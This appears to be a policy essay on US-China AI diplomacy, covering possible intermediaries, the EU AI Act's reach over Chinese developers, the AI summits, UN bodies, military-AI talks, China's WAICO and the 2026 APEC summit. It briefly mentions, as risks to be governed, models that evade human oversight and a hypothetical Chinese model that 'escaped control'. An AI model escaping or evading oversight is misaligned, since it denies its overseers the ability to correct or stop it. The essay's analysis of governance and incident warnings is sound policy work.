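The United States may not need an intermediary to talk to China about AI. In 1971 Pakistan carried messages between the two governments and helped arrange Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing. Pakistan was useful because they had no regular high-level contact, and they needed its help less once they did. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that by September 2026 American and Chinese officials had agreed to keep meeting about AI. An intermediary would matter more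 if that dialogue collapsed, for example in a trade dispute after the truce expires in January.

Singapore is the best comparison because it has already brought Chinese and Western experts together to agree on research priorities. It acted as host and did not try to negotiate for anyone. It belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and cooperates with the American military, but is not a treaty ally of the United States.

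Even so, Singapore's position has a drawback. The US government already suspects companies there of diverting chips to China, so a test that involved advanced chips and Chinese engineers would attract American attention, though one that used a small rented server probably would not.

Britain knows more than Singapore about testing the most capable models, but China has less reason to see Singapore as an American ally. The two countries would do better to combine these strengths than to compete for the role of mediator. British specialists could help design a test, and Singapore could run it.

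### European law and Chinese developers

The EU can question a Chinese company about its model without Beijing's agreement. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these developers have had to prepare technical documents and publish a summary of their training data. Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

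The stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test for serious dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate multiplies the parameters that a model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces in its training data, and then by six. For DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 that gives:

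6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is about a third of the threshold, although V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. That power matters more for Chinese companies than for American ones, because chip shortages have pushed Chinese companies to train models efficiently.

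Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk. If a Chinese developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's release and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. It would have to answer questions about training that it never saw.

Earlier cases under other European laws suggest how Chinese developers may respond to European regulators. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content after the company ignored her request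 to withdraw the app or comply with the law.

A separate Italian case went better. The competition authority opened an investigation in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case around the end of the year after the company promised clearer warnings. DeepSeek negotiated with a European regulator about a fault in its model, though a minor one, and changed its service as a result.

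The AI Office has a basis for similar contact about greater dangers, but this would require the companies to take part. In August 2025, no Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. A company that earns little in Europe could leave, and its published weights would still circulate there. Companies that want European customers, such as Alibaba, have more reason to cooperate.

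Such contact would also remain narrow. The companies would answer for their own products but would not speak for the Chinese government, and the AI Act does not cover military systems. The AI Office must protect trade secrets, so it could not freely pass a Chinese company's test results to the American government. But if a Chinese developer reported that its model had escaped control, European officials might learn of it before American officials, and could warn the operators of affected networks without revealing how the model worked.

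## Summits, the United Nations and China's own proposals

Most governments discuss AI with both China and the United States only in large multilateral meetings, which produce almost nothing binding. The AI summits and the conferences on military AI end in voluntary declarations, and UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. A Council of Europe convention on AI does bind its parties, but it exempts national security. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but China has not signed it.

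Even a voluntary text gives some idea of what a government will accept in public. The table lists the main ones.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
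| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
| American UN resolution, March 2024 | No vote needed | Sponsor | Supported |
| Chinese UN resolution, July 2024 | No vote needed | Supported | Sponsor |
| Members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2 | Against | For |
| Russian UN draft, November 2026 | 79 to 57, in committee | Against | For |
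| Hague call on military AI, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña document on military AI, February 2026 | 35 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and invited China despite objections from Liz Truss, a former prime minister. A Chinese vice minister of science attended, and China signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not commit its signatories to any tests or limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that states should help to test new models before release.

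In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders again met without China, but China attended the ministers' meeting the next day. It did not sign the ministers' statement, which remains the most specific safety text of the summit series. The signatories identified two severe risks, models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, and proposed to work out thresholds for such risks. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, went further than its government on this point by joining the companies' pledge to set thresholds.

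France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the agenda to investment, jobs, energy and open access. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Delegates did not settle the thresholds that ministers had proposed in Seoul.

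China and the United States both signed the declaration at India's summit in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, and its main safety measure was a voluntary collection of testing tools. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the text set no binding rules.

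Safety lost ground only partly because the guest list grew. China had already attended the Bletchley summit, where the language on catastrophe was strongest. Each host also set its own agenda. France wanted investment, and India wanted access for poorer countries. The American government also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits.

The most durable result of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that Yoshua Bengio chairs. It groups the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, and does not recommend policies. Nominees from about 30 countries, including China, advise the writers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. TIME reported that China backed the second edition but the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

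There is some evidence that Chinese officials use the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among experts in July 2026. Some of them said that the report's three risk categories now appear in Chinese AI law. The categories are general enough that Chinese officials could have found them elsewhere, but a shared way of sorting risks would help negotiators whichever side wrote it.

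### The United Nations

In 2024 China and the United States still supported each other's resolutions at the United Nations. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI skills in developing countries, with American support. Each included language useful to its sponsor. The American resolution included a request that states not use AI that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese one included a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Beijing can cite against chip controls. Neither resolution created enforceable duties, so each government gave up little by supporting the other's.

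In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, again without a vote. By February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, the United States objected to both bodies. Its representative demanded a recorded vote and called them a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. China voted yes, as did American allies in Europe and Asia.

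Washington's reasons, according to AP (2026), were that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it thought the UN had chosen the panel in a "non-transparent" way. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The worry about authority seems misplaced, since the panel can only assess evidence and has two American and two Chinese members.

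The worry about influence has slightly more support. Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, presented some of its findings in Geneva in July. Xinhua's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026) reports that he said poorer countries lacked the ability to test models and audit their security, and that China was systematically building that ability through the UN. Only the first point is a finding. The second praises his own government, although Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, chose which of his remarks to report.

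The panel wrote its first report in three months. It found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also estimated that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Experts in the July discussion thought the panel's views were converging with those of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads both, so this convergence is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

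The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states had a seat. Its organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting called for what Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes as an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, but it negotiated no rules. Some of the experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues thought the meeting was abstract, while others saw it as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance. A second session will take place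 in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

The United States and China argued openly at the Security Council in September. The American representative opposed handing responsibility to international organisations, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain powers of seeking a technological monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

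Two months later Russia introduced a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI and its support for the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly's committee on economic questions approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, but Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) gives 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

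This time many American allies voted with Washington, though for narrower reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. The EU said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN review before governments had discussed the substance, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. Most of these allies had voted for the panel nine months earlier, so they were probably rejecting Russia's attempt to shape the panel's work rather than the panel itself. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a proper part in the New York session.

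### Military AI

The UN panel, the dialogue and both 2024 resolutions exclude military uses of AI, so governments discuss those elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the conference in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for further work. The United States, but not China, also accepted the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, which added that people remain responsible for what military AI does and must stay appropriately involved.

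In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a longer list of measures, such as clear chains of command, testing, training and sharing information about national oversight. China and the United States did not sign. China also did not join the more than 50 countries that had endorsed a separate American declaration on military AI.

Support fell as the texts became more specific. Nine months after the refusals in A Coruña, Bessent claimed that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in major military operations. The refusals are consistent with that claim if each leader accepts the principle but doesn't want other countries asking how his armed forces apply it.

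Autonomous weapons have their own talks at the UN. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to seek countries' views on them, with the United States in favour and China abstaining. Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported that the UN had put off discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). If so, no wider negotiation would push the United States and China to define their own understanding in the next year.

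### China's plan and its new organisation

China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. In his opening speech, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported.

The plan's 13 points cover computing power, open-source software, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. In the point on safety, China asks governments to assess risks, test systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, but sets no thresholds or deadlines. Just Security considers the plan more useful as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading than as a programme of action, and finds several similarities to Trump's AI plan, published three days earlier.

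Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the November 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump skipped, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai with Guterres present, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). No major Western government joined. Arab48 also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries.

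The agreement sets up an independent organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The summary in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) does not mention voting rules, a budget or any duty for members. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security. CAICT, China's government-affiliated testing institute, made the country's most practical offer on safety that month when it invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks.

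Supporters can fairly say that WAICO gives a voice to countries that other forums leave out. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives, while the G7 countries took part in all seven. Training and free models also match what governments asked for in Geneva. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares China's AI diplomacy to its Belt and Road programme of building infrastructure abroad, which has brought Beijing influence as well as contracts. Some experts in the July discussion called the launch an exercise in "optics" without clear commitments and said that few African countries had joined, although Arab48 counted ten, more than a third of the founders.

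Both sides could be right, because a poor country can gain training while Beijing gains influence. Members also do not have to choose between blocs. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in Beijing in 2016. Britain, Germany and France joined it against American advice and helped to write its rules, but China kept about a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions. As with the bank, WAICO's voting rules will be better evidence of Beijing's aims than its list of founders. So will its treatment of unwelcome findings, for example if a member wanted to publish a test showing that a Chinese model was unsafe.

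### APEC, November 2026

APEC has 21 members, works by consensus and makes no binding rules. It includes the United States and China, as well as Taiwan, which is important in chipmaking but has no seat at the UN. Its members approved a pact on AI in 2025, after Trump had left South Korea.

Trump attended the next summit, in Shenzhen in November 2026, and told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His reason, as quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, was that he did not want to destroy the technology's enormous potential.

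Headlines contrasted Trump's rejection of global AI rules with a call from Xi for coordination on safety. Xi does not seem to have made that call in his APEC speech, where he asked leaders to deepen cooperation on AI but gave no details. China's foreign ministry reported the request in its account of his separate meeting with Trump, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders do disagree about global governance, since Xi had asked for shared international rules in Shanghai in July. But their positions in Shenzhen were compatible, because Trump rejected global rules while Xi asked the United States to coordinate with China. Trump said the next day that the two would write joint guardrails.

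The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, asked APEC for the global governance that Trump had rejected. He called its absence an "enormous risk" and said that international frameworks were overdue.

### Wide forums and narrow ones

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Agreement becomes less likely as the number of governments that can block a clause grows. If each government has a 1 per cent chance of finding a clause unacceptable, the chance that all 193 accept it is 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14 per cent. With 28 governments, as at Bletchley, it is about 75 per cent, and with two it is 98 per cent.

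The calculation assumes that every government is equally likely to object. If the United States or China objects, excluding every other country does not remove the objection. That was the difficulty in A Coruña, where 35 smaller countries agreed but the United States and China did not.

A small group has a further advantage on frontier AI, because the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and could limit most large training runs without anyone else's help. But they could not contain the consequences by themselves, as the break-in at the Australian government portal showed. A government outside the group might be the last to hear of a danger, and would have little reason to enforce rules it had no part in writing.

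Small groups can also leave out the people best placed to notice harm. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups are often the first to hear from people whom AI has harmed. A small membership does not guarantee detailed texts either. The G7 is a group of wealthy democracies that does not include China. When its leaders met in France in June, they discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but their final texts did not mention the group's own scheme for companies to report on how they manage AI risks.

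The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a narrow negotiation can become a wide one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a committee of 18 nations. Countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968. The two superpowers had first settled the hardest parts between themselves. But China, which had no part in the talks, did not join until 1992, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise.

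Money can help close such a gap. About two dozen governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India joined only after richer members had agreed in 1990 to pay into a fund for poorer ones. Capacity-building could similarly help secure a safety agreement instead of competing with it. Rich countries could, for instance, pay for AI testers and emergency teams in countries that agreed to report incidents.

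Proposals for reforming the summits try to combine the two kinds of forum. Velasco and colleagues' blended model would leave the detailed work to a core group. They want the summits to stay focused on advanced AI, and they compare arrangements for hosting them and running a secretariat. Each host has chosen its own themes, and nobody in Paris was responsible for following up on the thresholds from Seoul. A permanent secretariat would address that lack of continuity, but it could not stop a host from dropping a subject or make either power sign.

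The experts whom Tanner and colleagues quote doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One thought the UN should coordinate existing bodies. This suggests that the two powers should first agree on a common form for incident warnings. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in 2027, could then invite other governments to adopt it, and the UN could help poorer ones staff an office to receive the warnings. Trump's objection to global regulation need not prevent this, because a common form for warnings does not restrict anyone's models.
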